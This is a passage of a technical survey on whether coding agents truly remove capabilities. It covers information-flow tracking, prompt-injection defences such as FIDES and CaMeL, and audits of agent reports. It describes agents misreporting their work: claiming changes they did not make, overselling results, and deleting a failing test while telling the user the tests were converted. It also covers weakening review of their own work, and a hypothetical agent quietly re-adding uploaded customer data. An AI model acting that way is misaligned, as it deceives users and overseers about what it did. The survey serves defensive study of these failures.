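4. Delete `upload_usage` and its call at checkout.
5. Add four fields to the message in `diagnostics.py`.
6. Run the tests and report that the upload is gone.

Session tracking follows text through the agent, from the files it read to the files it wrote, whereas static taint analysis follows customer data through the shop. Here the owner would want to know whether the code added in step 5 derives from the function read in step 2. Comparing syntax trees can't connect the two, but the log shows that the agent read the function before it wrote the code.

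### What a language model does to labels

Taint rules work on programs because each instruction has a known effect. The line `report["basket"] = usage.basket` copies one value, so the label moves with it. A language model produces new text from its whole context, meaning all the text it is working from, and no rule specifies which input words led to which output words.

If the model paraphrases what it read, for instance by renaming every field and building the message in a different order, a tool that looks for copied text may find nothing. Text can also influence the model without being copied. If a comment in `usage.py` mentions that the sales team relies on the data every Monday, the agent might keep the data flowing for that reason, even though its edit contains no words from the comment. This is an implicit flow, but the decision happens inside the model, where there is no `if` statement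 to inspect.

A tracker can treat everything in the context as having influenced everything the model wrote afterwards, or it can estimate which parts influenced which outputs. The first approach misses little but labels far too much as influenced. The second is more selective, but it can miss real influences and label false ones.

### FIDES and CaMeL

FIDES, a Microsoft system, starts from the first assumption. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, designed it against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email. Every message and tool result has two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. As in Denning's lattice, combining data combines the labels. Anything that includes untrusted text is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every part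 may read the whole. If m₁ to mₙ are the messages in the model's context, then

label(response) = label(m₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(mₙ)

Before each tool call, an ordinary program checks the labels against a policy. One policy allows an action with consequences, such as a bank transfer, only if no untrusted text influenced the call. Another allows the agent to send data only if every recipient has permission to read it.

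With these rules alone, a single untrusted email would block most actions for the rest of the session. FIDES therefore stores untrusted content in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to a tool. If the model needs information about the content, it can query a second model that has no tools, and the system can restrict the answer to yes or no, which is too short to carry an attacker's instructions.

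FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy. It blocks forbidden direct flows, but an observer could still infer information from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive because the agent could hardly do anything publicly visible after reading confidential data.

They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attackers' goals in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent without defences, and none against FIDES with its policies on. A simpler agent with labels and policies but no variables also stopped every attack. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

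| Setting | No defence | Labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of the loss came from GPT-4o mixing up variables, and the stronger model o1 did better. Both models are old, so current ones would probably lose less. Other failures resulted from the policy's design, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. FIDES also needs extra model calls to query the second model, though Costa and colleagues did not optimise this.

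CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading more strictly. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, one model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a restricted Python program. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from untrusted text. The interpreter stores each fact with a record of its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, policies written as Python functions check these records and allow or deny the call.

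Malicious text can change a value in CaMeL, such as an address, but it can't add a step to the plan. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), designs of this kind therefore fail when untrusted data determines which steps are needed. The planner also has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) got reasonable results only after adding descriptions of every tool's output format. Both limits would matter in the shop, because a coding agent usually doesn't know which files to edit until it has read some of them.

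CaMeL can also leave ordinary tasks unfinished, and it needs more computation. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. It stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as an undefended agent.

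### How NeuroTaint audits a finished session

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines session logs after the session, so it doesn't block anything or slow the agent down. The user lists which tools are sources, such as a web search, and which are sinks, such as sending an email. NeuroTaint then tries to estimate which sources influenced a sink.

NeuroTaint first builds a provenance graph, a record of where information came from and went. Each node is a tool call, with its inputs, labels and session. Each link between nodes records the source involved, how NeuroTaint detected the link and a confidence level. When the agent saves a note to memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels with it and restores them when the agent reads the note. In one example, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast on the first day and uses it in a report on the fourth.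 The second session contains no trace of the original document, but the restored label connects the report to that document.

When the agent calls a sink, NeuroTaint compares the text going into it with every source that could have reached it. It makes up to four comparisons:

- **Marker:** NeuroTaint adds a unique random string to the source text. If the string turns up in the sink, the agent copied it.
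- **Shared wording:** For source text s and sink text a, it finds their longest common subsequence, LCS(s, a), and calculates |LCS(s, a)| / min(|s|, |a|). The usual alarm threshold is 0.15.
- **Shared meaning:** A small language model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. NeuroTaint raises an alarm if the similarity is at least 0.60, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
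- **Shared passages:** It splits a long source into short pieces and compares each one, so that a single relevant paragraph isn't lost among many irrelevant ones.

If all four find nothing, NeuroTaint runs a counterfactual test. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the decision.

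Nobody runs the agent again, so the answer is another model's prediction. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes a more direct way to test search agents, by deleting one document from the results and replaying the session from that point. The same method could test a coding agent, but each replay might take as much compute as finishing the original job. The agent might also write different code the second time by chance, so one replay would prove little.

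### NeuroTaint's scores

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, information from a source is supposed to influence a sink. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent and used the majority result. NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921, a recall of 0.935 and an F1 of 0.928, while FIDES had an F1 of 0.522. The audit took an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution.

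| Type of scenario | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: wording carried over | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Flow: meaning kept through several rewrites | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Flow: across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Flow: decision influenced without copying | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow: other kinds | 28 | 27 | 10 |
| No flow: sink on the same topic as the source | 14 | 14 | 9 |
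| No flow: model could have known the content anyway | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| No flow: other | 180 | 1 | 94 |

The same team built the detector and the benchmark, although they finalized the labels before comparing the two systems. NeuroTaint had almost no advantage over FIDES on two benchmarks from other researchers. Its F1 was 0.994 against 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent, and both scored 0.760 on part of ToolEmu. Those benchmarks label unsafe actions rather than flows of information, so the scores don't show which system tracks information better.

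The FIDES score is a weak baseline. A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have an F1 of 0.667, well above FIDES's 0.522. FIDES raised no alarms on four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. This suggests that the test setup did not recognise the tools in those frameworks. Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to block actions during a session, and its cautious labelling should miss few flows within a session.

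Recall is also hard to interpret, because the labels describe the flow each scenario was designed to produce, whether or not it occurred. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the scenarios instead of GPT-4.1-mini, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. The stronger model probably refused many of the planted instructions, so the expected flows never happened but were still counted as misses.

### Labelling the deleted code

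These systems were designed to defend against malicious text from outside, not against an agent's own incomplete compliance. Costa and colleagues assume that the user and the model are trustworthy, and Cai and colleagues assume an attacker who can publish web pages or send emails. The web shop case has no attacker, and if the owner's files counted as trusted, the FIDES policy on consequential actions would let the agent edit `diagnostics.py` without an alarm.

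The tracking itself could still be useful with different sources and sinks. The following is a proposal that nobody appears to have tested:

1. Record every file the agent reads, every command it runs and every edit it makes.
2. After the session, take the deleted lines from the diff. Mark each earlier event that showed those lines to the agent as a source.
3. Treat every later edit that adds code, a setting or a dependency as a sink.
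4. Ask which of those edits derive from the deleted code, and have a reviewer read them.

An audit after the session suits this tracking better than a system that blocks actions, because nobody knows for certain which lines the agent will delete until it deletes them. To enforce such a rule during the session, the owner would have to specify the code in advance.

In the sample log, the source is the text of `upload_usage` from step 2, and the only sink is the edit in step 5. Both mention the customer's number, the pages, the times and the basket, so a comparison of wording or meaning would probably connect them. The counterfactual test might too, since an agent that had never seen `upload_usage` would have little reason to add those four fields to a diagnostic message. The reviewer would then see the new fields next to the function they came from. The owner could also put a marker in the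 old function before the session to reveal any copy that kept the marker.

The log also has to cover the shell, because a command can copy a file without the text passing through the model. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a shell for agents that observes which files each command opens, combines their labels, and attaches the result to every file the command changes. The labels persist across sessions, and the agent's commands can't alter them. Each command took 412 to 982 milliseconds, compared with 61 to 78 in a plain sandbox, and whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer.

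Protecting the log from tampering matters if it is to serve as evidence. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agent researchers rarely report whether their logs would reveal tampering. It also distinguishes between information that influenced a result and information that justifies it. The proposal needs a similar distinction. If the agent copied the error handling from `upload_usage` into the card payment routine, that edit would derive from the deleted code but upload nothing.

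### False alarms after reading the whole repository

An agent usually has to read code before deleting it, and under the FIDES rule everything it writes afterwards would count as derived from that code. If the agent made 40 edits after opening `usage.py` and one of them restored the upload, the tracker would flag all 40, for a precision of 2.5%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case label explosion, in which every piece of data has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

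FLOWSH would spread the label even faster because it keeps one label per file and treats opening a file as reading all of it. A search across the repository would open `usage.py`, and a test run might too. Any file the same command changed would then inherit the label, even if the agent never looked at the upload function.

Kim and colleagues' results show that this can stop an agent from finishing its tasks. When a task involved only untrusted data, only confidential data or neither, the agent completed all 24 runs without asking for approval. When it involved both, the agent completed only 6 of 27, mostly because FLOWSH blocked steps that needed approval. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, FLOWSH asked for approval only 0.4 times per completed task, but the files started out as trusted and public, and only data from some network addresses counted as untrusted. In the proposed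 removal check, the label would start inside the repository, where the agent does most of its reading.

Dividing the work among several agents might help. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents on thousands of tasks, with labels that could spread but never disappear. The labels affected fewer steps when there were more agents or when particular agents handled the sensitive steps, but no arrangement completely stopped them from spreading. For the shop, one agent could read and delete the upload while another made the remaining edits without seeing it. The second agent could still restore the fields, however, if it found them elsewhere in the shop.

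FIDES suggests another way to limit what the agent sees. The old function could stay in a variable while a second model answered narrow questions, such as whether a given file contains an upload. The agent could then delete the function without its text entering the context. Costa and colleagues did not test these restricted answers, and a removal that spans many files would need a lot of them.

NeuroTaint's comparisons are more selective than a label on the whole context. It wrongly flagged only one of the 180 ordinary scenarios without a flow, but it flagged all 14 in which the source and the sink merely concerned the same topic. That sample is small, but most of a shop's code is about customers, orders and pages, so unrelated edits could easily resemble the deleted function. The thresholds might also need to be higher for code, because any two Python functions share keywords and common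 phrases. The counterfactual test can't correct these false positives, because NeuroTaint runs it only when the text comparisons find nothing.

A second model could review the alarms. When Cai and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether the flagged actions were unsafe, it rejected all 16 false alarms and 8 of the 187 correct ones. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a similar check, in which a separate model compares the text the agent wants to send with all the labelled records, looking for paraphrases and indirect references. For a removal, the second model would compare the new edit with the deleted function and judge whether the edit still sends the data. VulCoCo makes the same comparison for vulnerable functions, but here the candidates would come from the session log.

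### Code that doesn't derive from the deleted function

A removal can fail even if the agent never reuses the deleted code. Code that sends a few fields to a web address is routine, and a model can write it from general knowledge. An agent might find the name `upload_usage` in a search, delete the function with a command that never displays its contents, and later write a new upload for the diagnostics routine. The log would then contain no record of information passing from the old function's code to the new upload.

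If the agent did read the old function, the FIDES rule would flag the new code along with everything else. The counterfactual test might find no influence, because the agent could have written the same code without the source. TaintBench counts raising no alarm as correct in its six scenarios where the model could have produced the content from what it already knew, and NeuroTaint raised only one alarm across them. But if a detector raised no alarm here, the shop's owner would not learn from it that the removal had failed.

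The counterfactual test has a similar problem when the same information appears in several sources. The four fields might be listed in `load_usage`, the database layout and an old test as well as in `upload_usage`. NeuroTaint neutralises one source at a time, so if it blanked out `upload_usage`, the judging model could reasonably conclude that the agent would have found the fields elsewhere. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), which applies a comparable test to an agent's stored beliefs, grades a dependency as weak if other support remains. The owner could neutralise all the sources together, but would first have to find them.

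Like a diff, session tracking also misses a second upload that existed before the edit, because the agent may never open that code.

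## Records of deployed agents and the burden of false alarms

A check for failed removals can raise mostly false alarms if failures are rare, so whether it is worth running depends partly on how often removals fail. Records of agents working on real projects should be the best source for this rate, but so far researchers have mostly searched them for the broader category of cases where an agent's account of its work doesn't match what it did.

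### Descriptions that don't match the code

Coding agents often deliver their work as a pull request, a proposed change with a description for the people who decide whether to merge it. If an agent says it removed a capability that is still in the code, the description doesn't match the code. A reviewer could look for such mismatches without writing a separate rule for each capability.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, did this for 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. They took them from *AIDev* (2026), a public collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub, and gave each one a similarity score between 0 and 1:

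s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × files + 0.3 × task

"Scope" measures whether the length of the description fits the amount of changed code. "Files" measures whether the agent changed the kinds of files it mentions, such as tests. "Task" measures whether the wording fits the type of job. A score below 0.61 counted as a high mismatch.

By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a high mismatch. The rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. It was 4.0% for chores and 3.5% for refactoring, compared with 1.5% for new features. Chores and refactoring probably include most cleanup of old code.

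Two of the researchers also classified 432 pull requests by hand, all of whose descriptions matched the code only partly or not at all. The most common problem, at 45.4%, was claiming changes the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained placeholder or boilerplate text. The web shop agent's report that the upload is gone might belong with the omissions, since the agent did delete `upload_usage` but didn't mention the four fields it added elsewhere.

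Many of the false claims may come from unfinished work. Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 high-mismatch pull requests, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those 234. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty diffs and for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that agents sometimes described a plan they never carried out. For the other four agents, maintainers accepted about 62% of high-mismatch pull requests, compared with just over 80% of those agents' other pull requests.

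The score makes many errors. On 600 pull requests labelled by two of the researchers, it had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548, which fits 23 correct flags, 8 wrong ones and 19 misses. The researchers chose the threshold using labelled examples of this kind, which may inflate these figures. The score also seems to have flagged about 5% of the sample but only 1.7% of the full collection, so flagged pull requests were overrepresented in the sample and recall across the full collection is probably lower than 0.548. Another method, which compared the meaning of the description and the code, did much worse. It flagged 60% of all the pull requests and had a precision of 0.083 on the labelled sample.

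Even a perfectly calibrated score of this type would probably miss the web shop's failed removal. A short description would fit the small edit, mention no unchanged files, and use wording that suits a cleanup job. None of the score's three parts depends on what the program does, so the 1.7% isn't an estimate of how often removals fail.

### Language models as readers of descriptions

A language model can read the changed code and judge whether the description is true. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, tested this on commits, which are recorded changes with a short message attached. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite accurate messages to make them false in one of seven ways, such as naming the wrong file, turning "add" into "remove" or giving a false purpose. After filtering, they had 19,967 false messages and 32,160 accurate ones. A manual check of 700 false messages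 confirmed that 694 were false.

Six open models then judged each message. The paper reports an average recall of 85.95% and an average specificity, the share of accurate messages that a model correctly accepts, of 63.8%. These two labels appear to be swapped, because averaging the paper's detection rates for each type of false message, weighted by the number of messages of that type, reproduces the figures labelled specificity. If so, the models caught about 64% of the false messages and wrongly flagged about 14% of the accurate ones. The most accurate model overall, gpt-oss-20B, caught 80% and wrongly flagged 11%.

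In everyday use, false descriptions would be much rarer than in this dataset. If 1.7% of descriptions were false, only about 7% of the alarms from a model with the average error rates would be correct.

False purposes were the hardest type for most models to detect. With a plain prompt, gpt-oss-20B caught 96% of the messages that claimed an extra change but only 52% of those that gave a false purpose. In one false-purpose case, a developer had deleted a debugging line from the database Apache Doris to fix a bug, but the altered message gave better monitoring as the reason. The model confirmed that the line was gone and accepted the message, and it did so again when given more of the surrounding code, worked examples or instructions to reason step by step.

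A model could make the same mistake in the web shop. The diff would show the deletion of `upload_usage`, as the agent's message says, and the model might not check whether the deletion had achieved its purpose. The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. However, the commits were small, averaging 36 lines per diff, and a false purpose may be harder to spot in a long edit.

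### Overselling in real sessions

Unlike a pull request, which contains only the finished edit, a session log also shows what the agent had seen when it wrote its report. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, Selena Zhang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

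They looked for overselling, defined as statements that would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the log supports. A statement counted only if the agent could easily have given an accurate report. They called a case severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as an untested change going live.

Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions using a written rubric. Claude Fable drafted the rubric from a short description and annotated examples, and the Transluce team revised it by hand. The team tested the rubric on 100 random sessions, checked cases flagged as severe, and compared the verdicts with a small set they had labelled themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict, and the team used the disagreements to revise the rubric again. They designed this process mainly to avoid false accusations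 of severe overselling. Transluce doesn't report the judge's precision or recall, so its error rate is unknown.

| Sessions | Number judged | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public (SWE-chat) | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The two groups may differ in their users, tasks and models, so the table doesn't explain why overselling was so much rarer at Transluce. The study also found severe cases of agents weakening the review of their own work in 1.9% of the public sessions.

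In one of Transluce's examples, an agent was removing an automatic-commit feature from a program and had to update the tests to match. It deleted a test that it had failed to convert, noted this in its reasoning, and then told the user that the tests had been converted. The false statement was about the tests, and the agent may well have removed the feature itself.

Under the rubric, the rating of the web shop's failed removal would depend on what the agent knew. If the agent added the four fields and then reported that no usage data left the shop, the log would contradict the report. If it sincerely regarded the fields as diagnostic data, the judge should not call the case severe. If there was a second upload that the agent had never seen, the case would not count as overselling, even though the owner's data would still be leaving the shop.

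Transluce found omissions harder to catch than active misbehaviour, because the judge had to check the whole log for something that wasn't there. Without the full codebase, it also wasn't always clear from a log how much a skipped test mattered. An upload that the agent overlooked would present both problems.

### Removing old code at Uber, Meta and DoorDash

Large companies were removing code automatically before they used coding agents for it. *Introducing Piranha* (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, 2020) describes a tool that Uber used to delete around two thousand old feature flags. Piranha ran at an engineer's request or on an automatic schedule. It took the name of a flag and the behaviour to keep, found the flag in the syntax tree, and deleted the branch that was no longer needed. Deleting all the code this made unreachable would have required reachability analysis. The team considered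 a sound and complete analysis impractical, so they wrote rules for the patterns they saw in Uber's code. The flag's owner reviewed each edit and could finish the cleanup by hand.

Meta's *automating dead code cleanup* (2023) describes a system that looks for dead code across the whole company by combining a map of code dependencies with logs of what runs in practice. Over five years, the system deleted more than 100 million lines in over 370,000 change requests. Analysing the whole map at once, instead of one function or variable at a time, increased the amount of dead code removed from one of Meta's largest codebases by nearly 50%.

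Meta prefers to leave some dead code in place rather than risk deleting code that is still in use, so its system also searches for the code's name as plain text, because some languages can call a function using its name as text. The web shop's owner has more reason to worry about leftover code, which might keep sending customers' data. If logs show that nobody has used a page for months, Meta has a good reason to delete the code behind it. But an upload that hasn't run since an edit may still be able to run, as Power Peg was at Knight Capital.

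DoorDash's system is the best-documented case of coding agents removing code in everyday work. Chandratre and Datar (2026) report in *Automating Feature-Flag Cleanup at Scale with a Multi-Agent LLM System* that the company has over 60,000 feature flags and creates about 2,300 more each month, and that an engineer needs one to two hours to remove one by hand. A flag's name, the function that looks up its value and the code that depends on it are usually in separate files. DoorDash turned to language models because tools like Piranha can't follow these connections between files.

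One agent finds every reference to an old flag and looks up in DoorDash's experiment system which setting customers currently get. The default written in the code may differ, and an agent that relied on it could keep the wrong behaviour. An engineer confirms the choice. A second agent then edits a separate copy of the repository. It may open a pull request only if the program builds, the tests pass and cover at least 95% of the changed lines, and a static analyser finds no problems. The system stops any agent that runs for more than an hour.

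Of the 50 removals described earlier, engineers accepted without changes all 6 simple ones, 14 of the 18 medium-difficulty ones and 11 of the 26 complex ones. Chandratre and Datar observed no bugs or regressions from any of the 50.

The paper is less clear about how many first attempts left old code behind. The five that engineers had to finish certainly did. Of the 14 that needed revision, six had too little test coverage. The paper describes the other eight as incomplete removals in one place, and as six faulty changes to tests and two unused variables in another. Between 7 and 13 of the 50 first attempts (14% to 26%) were therefore incomplete. An unused variable can't do anything, so the share that left a working capability behind could be much lower.

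None of DoorDash's automatic checks directly tests for the old behaviour. The coverage rule applies to lines that the agent changed, so it doesn't cover old code that the agent left in place. The engineers who reviewed the pull requests had to notice that code themselves.

### Failures that nobody recorded

No published record shows how many removals by coding agents fail. Gong and colleagues sorted pull requests into categories such as bug fixes and chores but had no category for removals, and Transluce's figures don't separate removals either. *AIDev* lists as open research questions how agents' pull requests add and delete code and how well their descriptions match the changes.

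Field records also depend on somebody noticing the problem. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies of repositories in which many pull requests from agents received no human review. In *What to Cut?*, Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026) found that 75.6% of the merged Python pull requests in their sample were not revised between submission and merging. The record doesn't show whether reviewers read these carefully and found nothing to change or didn't read them at all.

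A failed removal is especially easy to overlook because the program keeps working. In 2018, a widely used JavaScript library called event-stream gained a dependency that stole the keys to Bitcoin wallets. Zhang and colleagues recount that the change came with a message describing a routine update, and that the theft went unnoticed for several months. Anyone studying the project's history during that time would have classified the change as harmless.

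### How many alarms would be right

Since the failure rate is unknown, the most an owner can do is work out what a check would deliver at several possible rates. Let p be the share of removals that fail, r the check's recall and f its false positive rate. Then

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose, for illustration, that a company checks 1,000 removals with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%.

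If 2% of 1,000 removals fail, there are 20 failures and 980 successes. The check catches 16 of the failures and wrongly flags 49 of the successes, so only about a quarter of its 65 alarms are correct. The table compares this with failure rates of 10%, the share of DoorDash's removals that an engineer had to finish, and one third, roughly the share of accepted patches that kept the old code when Ebrahimi and colleagues added deletion-sensitive checks to deletion-heavy tasks.

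| Removals that fail | Correct alarms | False alarms | Failures missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 16 | 49 | 4 | 25% |
| 100 (10%) | 80 | 45 | 20 | 64% |
| 333 (one third) | 266 | 33 | 67 | 89% |

The same check looks poor in the top row and good in the bottom one, but an edit it doesn't flag deserves less trust in the bottom row. About 1 in 230 unflagged edits is a failed removal when 2% of removals fail, compared with nearly 1 in 10 when a third fail.

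When failures are rare, reducing false alarms improves precision more than catching the remaining failures does. At a 2% failure rate, a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate has 25% precision. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision to 29%. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% instead would increase it to 62%.

Watanabe and colleagues encountered this problem with real pull requests. They trained a model to predict which functions written by agents would be deleted before merging. About 1.6% of the functions were, not counting those that disappeared because someone deleted the whole file. The model had a recall of 82.5%, close to the one assumed above, but it wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the functions that survived. Its precision was 4.9%, or about 19 false alarms for every correct flag.

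### The cost of reviewing alarms

False alarms take time to dismiss. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied 433 alarms from a static analyser at the Chinese technology company Tencent, 328 of which were false. Developers there spent 10 to 20 minutes inspecting each alarm. At that pace, the company in the example would spend between 8 and 16 hours on its 49 false alarms. Including correct alarms, it would spend about 40 to 80 minutes for each failed removal it found. If a third of removals failed, it would spend 11 to 22 minutes.

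It may be reasonable to spend an hour or so checking false alarms in order to catch an upload of customers' data. The greater danger is that reviewers stop taking the alarms seriously. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false positives are a main reason why developers ignore or abandon static analysers.

The company can avoid most of this work by running the check only on removal requests. Suppose the 1,000 removals are among 20,000 edits, and the company checks them all. The other 19,000 edits can't contain a failed removal, because nobody asked the agent to remove anything, so a 5% false positive rate would add 950 false alarms. Precision would drop from 25% to less than 2%, and reviewers would need at least another 158 hours. The false positive rate would probably rise as well, because a check on every edit couldn't use a rule written for one capability.

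DoorDash can easily identify its removals because each one starts with a ticket for a specific flag. Elsewhere, the request may be one sentence in a longer conversation, such as "and stop sending the basket contents", and a filter might overlook it. A filter that lets in some ordinary edits is safer than one that misses removals. Adding 500 unrelated edits to the 1,000 removals would cause about 25 more false alarms, but a removal that the filter overlooked would never be checked.

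A language model could also review the alarms before a person sees them. The best method Du and colleagues tested at Tencent combined a language model with static analysis and eliminated 94% to 98% of the false alarms while keeping most of the correct ones. Across all the methods they tested, reviewing an alarm took 2 to 110 seconds and cost at most $0.12. A filter that removed 94% of the 49 false alarms would leave about three. If it kept all 16 correct alarms, precision would rise from 25% to about 84%.

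That result may not apply to removals. The Tencent alarms concerned three common programming errors, such as dividing by zero, and the model had to determine whether a particular path could occur. For the web shop, it would also have to determine whether the owner wanted the data on that path kept private. *Trusting the Tool* warns that coding agents used as filters can suppress real vulnerabilities as well as false alarms. If the filter wrongly dismissed a quarter of the correct alarms, the check's overall recall would fall from 80% to 60%.

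The company could also send alarms back to the agent so it can fix the edit, but an agent may not act on a correct warning. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, nine runs with the deletion warning turned on still ended with the feature missing, and the checker had reported the deletion in six of them. The company would therefore need to rerun the check on the revised edit before accepting it.
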